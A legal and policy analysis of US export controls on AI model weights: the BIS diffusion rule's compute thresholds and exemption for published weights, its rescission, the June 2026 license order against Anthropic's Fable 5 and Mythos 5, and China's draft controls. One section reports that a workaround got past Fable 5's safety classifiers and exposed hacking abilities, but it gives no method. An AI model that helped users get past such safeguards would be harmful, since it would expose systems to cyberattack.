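A threshold on compute also gives developers a reason to do some of the computing outside the training run. For example, a developer can use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one, whose own training run then uses relatively little compute. BIS anticipated this, so if more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train that model as well.

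Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and uses a fifth of them on unpublished text generated by its own older model. The older model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, and its weights are secret. The total is at least 1.3 × 10^26, so the new model is over the threshold. If the company had published the older model's weights, the 5 × 10^25 would not have counted, and the new model would probably have stayed under the threshold.

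### Who could receive controlled weights

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, a company needed a license to send controlled weights to any foreign country, even Canada. The main exemption was License Exception AIA (Artificial Intelligence Authorization). It depended on a list of the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. India, Israel, Poland and Singapore were not on the list.

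A company headquartered in a listed country could receive weights there without a license. It could also receive them at its facilities in most other countries, but not in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. Its ultimate parent company also had to be headquartered in a listed country, so a firm from elsewhere could not qualify by opening an office in one. For recipients based outside the listed countries, BIS would presume that it should refuse the license.

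The table shows how this would have worked for an American developer with a closed model trained using 2 × 10^26 operations, assuming no open model was as capable.

| Who gets the weights | What the developer needed |
|---|---|
| A French company in France | No license, if the storage was secure enough |
| An American company's data center in Brazil | No license, if the storage was secure enough |
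| A Brazilian company in Brazil | A license, which BIS would presumably deny |
| A Brazilian company's subsidiary in France | A license, which BIS would presumably deny |
| Everyone, through a public website | Nothing |

To meet the exception's security conditions, the recipient had to follow the federal government's standards for highly sensitive computer systems, vet its staff, and keep the weights on machines that no other organization used. It also had to limit how fast data could leave through each connection to the weights. If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the recipient had to restrict that connection to a narrow, well-defined interface.

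The six-month test is strict because even a connection of about 127 kilobytes a second, far slower than ordinary home broadband, would transfer a trillion parameters in that time, assuming two bytes per parameter, or 2 terabytes in total. Companies had until January 15, 2026 to meet these conditions.

BIS was more lenient about deemed exports. A company based in a listed country, including the United States, did not need a license under 4E091 to let permanent regular employees of any nationality work with the weights. It might still have needed one for a foreign contractor or visiting researcher.

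### Weights trained abroad or in the cloud

BIS also used a new foreign direct product rule, in § 734.9(l), to control weights that had never been in the United States. The rule treated a data center with advanced AI chips as a plant and the weights produced there as the plant's product. Most such chips were already subject to the EAR wherever they were made, so weights produced with them that met the definition in 4E091 were also subject to the EAR.

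A French company that trained a large closed model in France on Nvidia chips could therefore have sent the weights to a German company under License Exception AIA, but would have needed a US license to send them to a Brazilian one. The company could have avoided that requirement by publishing the weights, but not by finishing the training on other hardware, because BIS specified that further training did not change the weights' status.

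BIS said that nobody could train a model above the threshold without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made with US technology. The rule therefore covered many potential foreign competitors on paper, but BIS would have found it much harder to detect a private transfer of weights between two foreign companies than a shipment of chips.

Foreign companies can also rent computing power from American cloud providers. If a Chinese company's American subsidiary trains a model on rented servers in Virginia and collects the weights there, the weights have not left the country. But the subsidiary can then send them to its parent in Beijing with little chance of anyone noticing.

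BIS dealt with this in its know-your-customer guidance by adding a "red flag," a warning sign that exporters should look into. The red flag applied when a cloud provider helped train a 4E091 model for a company based outside the listed countries. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model and, if so, either apply for a license or tell the customer to get one. Otherwise the provider might have aided and abetted a violation.

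According to the National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*, the red flag effectively restricted certain cloud services for Chinese companies, which the chip rules had not clearly covered. It applied only to models above the threshold, and BIS told providers to investigate, so it was not quite a ban. BIS did not explain what a provider should do if a customer said it planned to publish the weights. A customer who posted the weights straight from the rented servers might have avoided a controlled export.

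### The exclusion for published weights

The first exclusion, in Note 1 to 4E091, was for weights that were "published" as § 734.7(a) defines the term. BIS did not strictly need to include it, because published weights were already outside the EAR.

The second part of Note 1 went beyond section 734.7, which does not protect a private version of an open model. BIS recognized that people often need to fine-tune open models for useful purposes, so it left such a version uncontrolled unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of a second figure, whichever was higher.

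Suppose the open model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train. If a company adds 2 × 10^25 more, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the main threshold, but the additional training is within the limit, so the company can export its private version freely. If it adds 3 × 10^25, it loses the protection of Note 1 and would normally need a license or an exception. With Llama 3.1 405B, the limit would have made no difference to most companies, because they could have added about 6.2 × 10^25 operations before the total reached 10^26 and the entry applied.

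In the introduction to the rule, BIS gave the fixed limit as 2 × 10^25, but the entry itself sets it at 2.5 × 10^25. The entry's figure is the one that applies. It is also exactly a quarter of 10^26, so the figure in the introduction was probably a mistake.

BIS also did not make clear what the 25 percent was a percentage of. It referred to the training operations "defined in Note 2," but the entry had two notes with that number. One defined "operations," which suggests that BIS meant a quarter of the compute used to train the original model. The other described the compute needed to match the best open model, regardless of which model the company had started from. The ambiguity would not have mattered until somebody published a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, because a quarter of any smaller number is less than the fixed limit.

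### How better open models would have freed closed ones

Under the second exclusion, BIS did not control a closed model if a developer could match the best open model only by using more compute than the closed model had taken. Regulators would have applied it in three steps:

1. Find the most advanced published model, judging by a combination of widely used benchmarks.
2. Estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. Call this number T.
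3. Compare T with the operations used to train the closed model. If the closed model used fewer than T, its developer could export it without a license under 4E091.

Leaving aside models built on open ones, 4E091 therefore controlled unpublished weights only if the model's training compute was at least 10^26 operations and at least T. In January 2025 T was almost certainly below 10^26, so the exclusion exempted no models. But any open model that raised T above 10^26 would have raised the threshold for the whole industry. If somebody had published a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to match, every closed model trained with between 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 operations would no longer have been controlled.

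BIS explained that anyone who wanted a powerful model for harmful purposes would have "no incentive" to steal a closed one if a better one was free to download. The exclusion also fitted the rule's purpose of delaying the spread of each new generation of models while people studied its risks and developed safeguards. BIS expected foreign developers to keep producing models not far behind the leading ones, and thought that controls on any less advanced models would be ineffective.

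The best open model could come from any country, so a Chinese company could have removed closed American models from control by publishing a strong enough model of its own. This makes sense given BIS's reasoning, because an open model is equally useful to a would-be thief of closed weights wherever it was developed.

A more serious problem is that BIS described the exclusion as covering closed models "less powerful" than the best open one, but the test in the entry compared training compute, which is not the same as capability. Suppose T was 3 × 10^26 and a company used excellent secret methods to train a closed model with 2.5 × 10^26 operations. That model might well have been more capable than any open model, and worth stealing, but the exclusion would have exempted it from the control. BIS itself believed that closed developers had such methods.

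BIS also specified that T should not fall when researchers discovered more efficient ways to train models. This gave companies some certainty, since otherwise a closed model could have left the control list one year and returned the next. But it also meant that the exclusion would probably only have grown.

An exporter could rely on any published BIS guidance or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS to classify the model. Any answer would have depended on the choice of benchmarks. If an open model did very well on general tests, a closed model could have escaped control despite being much better at a particular task, such as hacking.

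### Why BIS left open weights alone

BIS chose not to control open weights because it knew of no open model trained on more than 10^26 operations and judged that the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones. Open-model developers had used less compute and lacked some of the secret methods that let closed developers get more out of the same compute.

BIS had also concluded that, "for now," the benefits of letting people publish weights without a license outweighed the risks. Small research groups could use open models to study safety and develop defenses against cyberattacks. Small companies could build products that the leading AI developers lacked the expertise to make, and BIS noted that many of the best translation applications came from such companies. Governments and independent researchers could also examine the models' risks for themselves.

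These reasons were all practical. The comparison between open and closed models could have changed within months, and so could the balance of benefits and risks. BIS wrote that it was "not today" imposing controls on open weights, and that the government would keep watching for heightened risks, as NTIA had recommended the previous July. It did not say that it lacked the legal power to control published weights or that the First Amendment prevented it from doing so, although it had discussed free expression at some length when explaining its narrow rule on gun files in 2020.

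The rule therefore gives limited support to the view that open weights should always be exempt. BIS exempted open weights because it thought controlling them was a bad idea in January 2025, although it also described the exemption as its general practice.

### Did the rule reward publication?

Larkspur, the hypothetical California company, has a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and wants to sell a copy of the weights to a hospital group in India. It needs a license, which BIS will presumably refuse. If Larkspur instead posts the weights on a public website, they are published and so no longer subject to the EAR, and both the hospital group and the Chinese military can download them. Larkspur doesn't have to notify BIS, wait, or test the model for dangerous capabilities before posting the weights.

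BIS's data center guidelines stated that nothing in them should prevent "intentional publication" of weights, data or code. The word "intentional" suggests that BIS did not mean to protect people who publish stolen weights. But Note 1 to the entry relied on the ordinary definition in § 734.7, which may cover leaked weights as well. If it does, a thief who posted a company's best model could also have raised T, which would have removed the controls on competitors' models.

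One objection to the rule is that it left published weights uncontrolled. BIS justified its presumption of denial by warning that a terrorist group with a single stolen copy of a model might have permanent access to everything the model could do. Publication would give every terrorist group in the world the same access. The rule strictly controlled even careful sharing with one foreign customer, but a developer frustrated by the licensing system could legally avoid it by publishing the weights, the least cautious way to share a model.

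But hardly any developer would have published its weights just to avoid the license requirement. Training an advanced model is extremely expensive, and a company that publishes the weights lets competitors offer the same model without paying for the training. BIS called weights "valuable intellectual property" and noted that the developers of the most advanced closed models held them closely. In the example, Larkspur would avoid a license application by publishing, but it would lose the sale to the hospital group and most of its other sales. The rule also left closed developers free to sell access through websites and programming interfaces, which is how most of them make their money. They could put the weights on their own servers in much of the world if the security was good enough.

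I think the reply is mostly right about incentives, because the rule burdened closed developers too little to push many of them into publishing their weights. The reply is less convincing for a company that doesn't depend on selling models, such as Meta, which makes most of its money from advertising, or for a newer company that wants developers everywhere to build on its technology. But companies like these publish weights for their own reasons and would have done so without the diffusion rule.

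That points to a different weakness, which the reply does not address. If the next generation of models was as dangerous as BIS feared, the control depended on every developer of such a model keeping its weights private out of commercial self-interest. BIS would have had to write another rule to stop a developer whose interests favored publishing.

### The rescission in 2025 and 2026

On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the diffusion rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told its enforcement staff not to enforce it. The department planned to publish a formal notice and a replacement later, and the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) advised that the earlier rules remained in effect in the meantime. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* describes the guidance on chips that BIS issued the same day, including a policy statement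 on chips used to train AI models.

The formal notice took another 18 months. The diffusion rule had legally taken effect on January 13, 2025, although companies did not have to comply until May. Entry 4E091 therefore remained in the regulations, but BIS had promised not to enforce it. The red flag for cloud providers also lost its force, and the National Law Review concluded that the gap for Chinese companies renting computing power appeared to have reopened.

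BIS formally rescinded most of the diffusion rule on November 19, 2026, when its interim final rule on remote access to chips took effect. The interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), notes that the diffusion rule "has never been enforced." Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS removed ECCN 4E091 but kept two parts of the diffusion rule. These parts, which do not control weights, are a license exception for companies that manufacture advanced chips and related equipment, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips.

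BIS does not appear to have replaced 4E091. Its summary of the new rule lists controls on chips and data centers but none on weights. Its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the administration's official term for AI, mentions only chips and servers. Closed weights can still be subject to the EAR as unpublished technology or software, but they no longer have their own entry.

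The new rule could still affect which models exist to be published. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to an overseas data center if they know the center will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance," BIS's measure of chip power, or roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. BIS will consider applications case by case. It excluded commercial recommender systems, such as those online stores use to suggest products.

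This partly replaces the red flag for cloud providers, which also applied to training on servers inside the United States. BIS describes the new restrictions as applying to exports to overseas data centers. However, the new license requirement does not depend on the size of the model the customer trains or on whether the customer plans to publish it. A Chinese company that intends to publish its weights needs computing power just as much as one that intends to keep them private, and the publication exemption does not cover chips.

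## The June 2026 license order for Anthropic's models

The diffusion rule would have required licenses for copies of closed weights, but it left foreigners free to use closed models through a website. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted that use. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the AI company Anthropic an is-informed letter on June 12, requiring a license before any foreign person could access its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone. Lutnick exempted a list of American institutions from part of the order on June 26 and withdrew all of it on June 30.

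In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) described the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Anthropic had not published the weights of either model, so the order did not directly test the publication exemption.

### The launch and the letter

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They shared an underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, but had different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners, who used it to defend computer systems. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts.

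A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily show the government their most capable models before releasing them. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), the order explicitly avoided a licensing system, which Trump's adviser David Sacks had opposed.

On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration that someone could get past Fable 5's safeguards. In *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, a Politico story, Cai and Haslett (2026) reported that the administration had asked Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, for feedback. On June 12, senior officials held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and urged the company to withdraw the model voluntarily.

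Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. Anthropic had to apply for an individual license before exporting, reexporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located," according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story. The requirement covered deemed exports, so it applied to foreign users inside the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

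### Two accounts of the dispute

Sacks and anonymous officials gave the administration's account. Sacks said officials had told Anthropic about the problem, and Amodei had called it minor and refused to fix it. In his view, Anthropic had prioritized keeping its consumer product on sale over safety. A White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings and that the administration felt it had "proof." Another called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours," according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

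Officials also believed that the workaround opened up the full hacking abilities of the more powerful model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. One official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defenses. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the order was also motivated by a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the order.

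Anthropic disputed most of this. It told reporters that the government had explicitly approved the launch of Fable 5, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials had first asked Anthropic, without giving details, to take the model down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued on the night of the order, described the workaround as narrow. The company said the workaround had revealed a few minor software flaws, all previously known, which other public models could find without one. It also said nobody had found a way to disable the safeguards in general. Anthropic argued that perfect safeguards were probably impossible for any developer, and that recalling models over a flaw like this one would stop nearly all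 new launches. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

Later that month Anthropic published test results in which several less capable models found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model that Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic stood to benefit from these results, but it named the models and described what they did. The administration does not appear to have published any technical findings, so outsiders cannot compare the two assessments.

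Officials had some reason to be cautious on June 12, even if Anthropic was right about the flaws. A major technology company had warned them about a model that Anthropic itself considered dangerous without safeguards. The public evidence does not settle whether Anthropic refused to cooperate, because both sides rely largely on people describing private calls.

### The exemption and the withdrawal

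Lutnick's second letter, dated June 26, removed the license requirement on Mythos 5 for the institutions listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the annex listed more than 100 institutions, all American, including large companies and government agencies. Fable 5 stayed under the original order. Lutnick could change the list "at any time," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

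The public version of the model, which had stronger safeguards, was therefore unavailable for longer than the version with fewer safeguards. This makes some sense if the government was mainly concerned about who could use the models, since it could check a list of 100 institutions but not Fable 5's users.

Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it said blocked the workaround in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often than before. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

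*US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026), a Reuters story, described the terms. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on protocols for Fable, Mythos and future models. The department's letter covered only Fable and Mythos, but it helped the department obtain the commitment on future models. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments.

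By then, OpenAI had limited the launch of its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. Critics told Reuters that the government's selection of "trusted" companies was neither fair nor transparent.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on one provision of ECRA and one of the EAR, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

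The ECRA provision, § 4817(b)(1), allows Commerce to impose interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies. The official text on GovInfo gives the example of "informing a person that a license is required for export," so Commerce may impose a control by sending a letter to one company. But the provision applies only to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)." Under that subsection of the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, the President leads a continuing process in which Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies identify technologies essential to national security. The process must include a period for public notice and comment.

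Lutnick does not appear to have cited any earlier decision under subsection (a) that covered Fable 5, Mythos 5 or similar models. Without one, § 4817(b)(1) gives the order little support. Congress let Commerce act without waiting for a full regulation, but only after the agencies had identified the technology.

The EAR provision, § 744.22(b), has no such precondition. It lets BIS require a license for specific exports of any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence bodies in certain countries, including China and Russia, will get the item or benefit from it. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for concern about this risk. But the firm said using the provision to cover every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose, was "without precedent."

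The government's best defense of the worldwide scope is probably that § 744.22(b) covers diversion. If Commerce had blocked only users in China and Russia, a Chinese intelligence agency could have opened an account through a company in another country. This would explain why the order covered Canada and France, but it explains less well why the order covered an engineer working under supervision at Anthropic's own offices. The argument also has no obvious limit, because a hostile agency could use nearly any online service through an intermediary, so BIS could always ignore the list of countries in its own rule. The order also did not restrict Americans, although an agency could have used an American intermediary just as easily.

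Both provisions also require Commerce to identify something that it controls. Mayer Brown noted that Commerce had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Under the EAR's definition, technology must be required for developing, producing or using some other item, and Lutnick did not name one. The unenforced entry for closed weights, ECCN 4E091, would not have helped him much, because it did not cover access through websites.

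Rozenshtein considered the weights the clearest fit for export controls, so an order covering only them would have been easier to defend. But it would not have affected customers. It would mainly have blocked access by Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including researchers the company needed to fix the safeguards.

Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could instead identify the technical features that concern it and publish a temporary control in ECCN 0Y521, a holding category on the control list. Other developers would then know whether their models were covered.

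### Is using a hosted model an export?

A user in Toronto who asks Fable 5 a question receives text, not the model's weights. For years, BIS had told companies that this kind of remote use did not export the software on the server.

In an advisory opinion on cloud computing, BIS (2009) told a company that renting out computing power over the internet was not subject to the EAR, because the provider did not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. Sending the customer controlled software or a nonpublic technical manual would still be an export.

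Under a second opinion, from January 2011, cloud providers did not need deemed-export licenses for foreign administrators who maintained their systems, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013). The opinion covered only customers' content on the servers, so a foreign employee who got access to other controlled software or technology might still need a license (DeButts, 2014).

The third opinion comes closest to Anthropic's situation. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concerns foreign users who ran a program on an American server, sending in data and receiving the processed results without downloading the program. BIS concluded that no export of software took place, even if the program was restricted encryption software and the user was a foreign government. It added that "there may be export of technology in this context."

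These opinions made Lutnick's order look like a reversal, but they did not rule the order out. BIS was applying the rules to particular facts, and it warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations. A company that rents out computers may know nothing about what its customers do with them, whereas Anthropic supplies both the computer and the model, and the model produces new material that the customer could not have written. The 2014 opinion supports Anthropic on whether using a model exports it, but the opinion's remark about technology could support an argument that some of the model's answers are exports.

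The deemed export rule creates another difficulty for the government, because BIS said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a post on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that treating a chat with Fable 5 as a release of the model would be "a considerable stretch."

The post also considers the reply that access to a model might amount to a release because users can copy its abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. But the EAR exclude object code from the deemed-export rule even though programmers can, with a lot of effort, reconstruct something like the source code from it. Distillation also requires far more questions than an ordinary user sends. The risk of distillation is a better reason to limit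 mass querying than to ban a single foreign employee from asking a single question.

BIS can regulate some services even when nothing is exported. In the 2009 opinion, it warned cloud providers that they were still subject to § 744.6, which required Americans to get a license for services they knew would directly assist certain missile programs or the making of chemical or biological weapons. BIS later extended its controls on Americans' activities to support for some foreign military-intelligence bodies. This power would have been a more natural basis for controlling a hosted model, but it covers only particular weapons and recipients, so it would not have justified an order against all foreigners.

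### The Remote Access Security Act

On January 12, 2026, five months before the order, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 (Crowell & Moring, *House passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill would give BIS power over remote use by adding "remote access" throughout ECRA alongside exports, reexports and transfers.

The *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), as printed in the Congressional Record, defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location. The definition applies only if the Commerce Secretary determines that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations but would not need their approval.

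Members were mainly thinking about Chinese companies that rent American chips. The bill's sponsor, New York Republican Michael Lawler, told the House that export controls "do not apply to remote access of items" under existing law. Representative Baumgartner said the bill concerned people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but the definition covers any foreign person. It also covers any item under ECRA's jurisdiction, which could include a closed model on an American server. If the bill had been law in June, Lutnick would have had a much better argument that he could restrict foreign customers' access to Fable 5.

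Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein treated the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power. The bill is good evidence of how House members understood the law, but weaker evidence of what ECRA means, because Congress sometimes passes a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. One supporter said only that existing law did not "explicitly" cover remote access.

The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee. On June 25, the advocacy group FDD Action was still urging Congress to pass it (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), and The Lobby's bill tracker lists Senate passage as pending (*Remote Access Security Act*). BIS's November rule on remote access to chips covered shipments of chips rather than customers' use of them, a more conventional use of its authority than the order to Anthropic.

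### Treating each answer as the export

A model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, in which case the EAR could apply to them whether or not a user receives the model. Rozenshtein raised this theory for answers that help people carry out cyberattacks, since the EAR control some of the software and equipment used in such attacks.

Just Security had argued for this theory before the order. It argued that the definition of technology depends on what information is for, not on who or what wrote it, and that the hosting company is the exporter because it decides who gets access and what safeguards to use. Civil penalties for export violations do not require proof of intent, so the company could be liable even if a user tricked the model into answering.

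But the theory has several weaknesses as a basis for the June order. Lutnick restricted the models, not particular answers, and did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone make or use. Most of what people ask a general-purpose model has nothing to do with weapons or hacking. The Harvard Law Review post adds that users have at most potential access to answers nobody has requested yet, and BIS does not count potential access as a release. And if the flaws Fable 5 found were already public, descriptions of them could be exempt as published information.

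Rozenshtein thought the government could justify a complete ban only as a precaution, on the ground that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers. The legality of the order would then depend on the facts the two sides disputed.

The theory would also be hard to apply. Just Security pointed out that experts can take hours to decide whether one document contains controlled technology. They also need to know the recipient's nationality and location, which users can lie about. A model would have to make the same judgment in seconds. A company that blocked every subject in which a controlled answer was possible would make its model far less useful for ordinary science and engineering.

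### Congress and the courts

On June 18, House Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had gone through the interagency and public notice process for emerging technologies and, if not, why it thought it could skip that process. They also asked for the factual basis for the military-intelligence finding and the criteria for lifting the order, and whether other public models, "including open weight models," had the same capability and remained unrestricted.

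Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered some similar questions at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, but BIS does not necessarily consult them in the same way before sending an is-informed letter. Kessler denied that the order was based on a phone call. He said the government had made its own assessment of the risks, and that this work was the responsibility of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce.

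Kessler's answer fits BIS's usual practice under § 744.22(b), but it does not address the other legal ground, § 4817. That section requires several agencies to take part in identifying an emerging technology, which is different from reviewing one letter.

At the same hearing, Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in Trump's June executive order. The order had made that path voluntary, but Kessler's answer gave developers reason to expect a license requirement if they declined it. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone.

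The only known lawsuit came from Legion LegalTech, a customer that makes litigation software and has employees in Canada. It had built its product on Fable 5, and it sued in federal court in Washington on June 23 to overturn the order. Legion argued that the order went beyond what ECRA and other statutes allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials," which IEEPA generally protects. That protection would have helped only if the government had relied on IEEPA, but Lutnick had cited ECRA.

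Legion might have had trouble getting a court to hear its case. In the gun-file case, the Ninth Circuit had held that ECRA blocks ordinary lawsuits over how Commerce carries out its export control functions. That decision does not bind judges in Washington, D.C. Courts also sometimes hear claims that an official has acted entirely outside a statute, but such claims rarely succeed.

Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so no judge had to decide it. Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process."

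### Did the publication exemption offer a way out?

The Harvard Law Review post suggests that Anthropic had "a plausible out" in § 734.7, which it describes as exempting software that has been "widely disseminated." The suggestion has some appeal because hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5. But as with Larkspur's hosted model, users could not get the weights or the code, so Anthropic had not published them. The argument is even weaker for Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

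A better version of the argument starts from the government's own theory that giving someone access to Fable 5 releases the model's technology. If that theory is right, Anthropic was releasing the technology to nearly anyone who opened an account, and § 734.7 lists subscriptions open to any individual as a way of publishing. On this view, if Commerce treated access as a transfer of the model in order to require a license, it could not deny that the public had received the model when Anthropic claimed the exemption.

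This argument would probably fail too. Anthropic does not allow people in China to use its products, so its subscriptions were not open to everyone. More importantly, subscribers could not give the model to anyone else, so it is hard to say that the technology was available without restrictions on further dissemination. The argument is a better reason to doubt that giving customers access to a model releases it. If access does not release the model, Anthropic did not export it to its customers and did not need the exemption for their access.

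### What the order means for open weights

Commerce imposed a worldwide license requirement in one afternoon, although it had no rule on AI models in force that it was willing to apply. It did not need a compute threshold or a new entry on the control list. A developer with unpublished weights therefore cannot assume that it may share them with foreigners just because no entry covers them. The June order did not raise the question of whether BIS could lawfully send such a letter to stop a developer from publishing weights for the first time.

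The order gives BIS no new power over weights that are already public, because § 744.22(b) covers only items subject to the EAR. Lutnick did not claim otherwise or try to change § 734.7. No court ruled on the order, so it is not a judicial precedent for controlling closed models either.

The order would also have been useless against an open model. Anthropic turned Fable 5 off within hours, added a classifier and turned it back on, which it could do only because it ran the model itself. A developer can't do any of this to copies that people have already downloaded.

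Commerce shut down a model because someone had found a gap in its safeguards, even though anyone may run an open model with no safeguards. Some people will see this as a reason to control open weights, but Anthropic's tests also support the opposite conclusion. If Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, stopping foreigners from using Fable 5 did little to keep that particular ability from them, and BIS cannot switch off a model that a Chinese company controls. Isaac Harris, who runs the nonprofit Frontier Security Institute, told Reuters after the withdrawal that there was "still a question mark" over how Washington would handle equally dangerous Chinese models with fewer safeguards.

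## China's October 2026 draft controls on model weights

In June 2026, while the US government was keeping foreigners from using Anthropic's closed models, Chinese officials were discussing whether to keep letting foreigners download China's open models. On October 16, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, a draft that would restrict exports of the country's largest and most capable models. The draft would not restrict models once they are public. A developer would probably need a license to publish a covered model for the first time, but the Commerce Ministry has promised to make that license nearly automatic.

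### The July 2026 talks

Chinese officials had been holding closed-door talks since June about foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, both open and closed, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The Ministry of Commerce led the talks with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. At that stage, the only known written proposal was an unofficial one from legal scholars.

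Reuters revealed the talks in early July. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), an essay from the Center for a New American Security, says some of the options went as far as barring public release. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* describes a plan to limit foreign downloads of weights while still letting customers abroad use the models online. The ministry's concerns went beyond dangerous uses of AI, as it also wanted to stop Western companies from buying China's star start-ups. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* says people in the industry reportedly warned regulators about tighter controls.

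Both sides can cite a speech President Xi Jinping gave at an AI conference in Shanghai on July 17, a day after the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model. He urged attendees to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source," but also called for laws, monitoring and emergency response systems to keep AI secure.

### A draft list and a duty already in force

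Announcement No. 48 proposes changes to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, a list the Commerce Ministry has revised several times since 2001. *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (吴, 2026), published on the state-run site China.com.cn, reproduces the announcement's main text. The draft would add 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI and the rest solar power and biomedicine. Companies could not export the 14 "prohibited" technologies and would need a license to export the 26 "restricted" ones.

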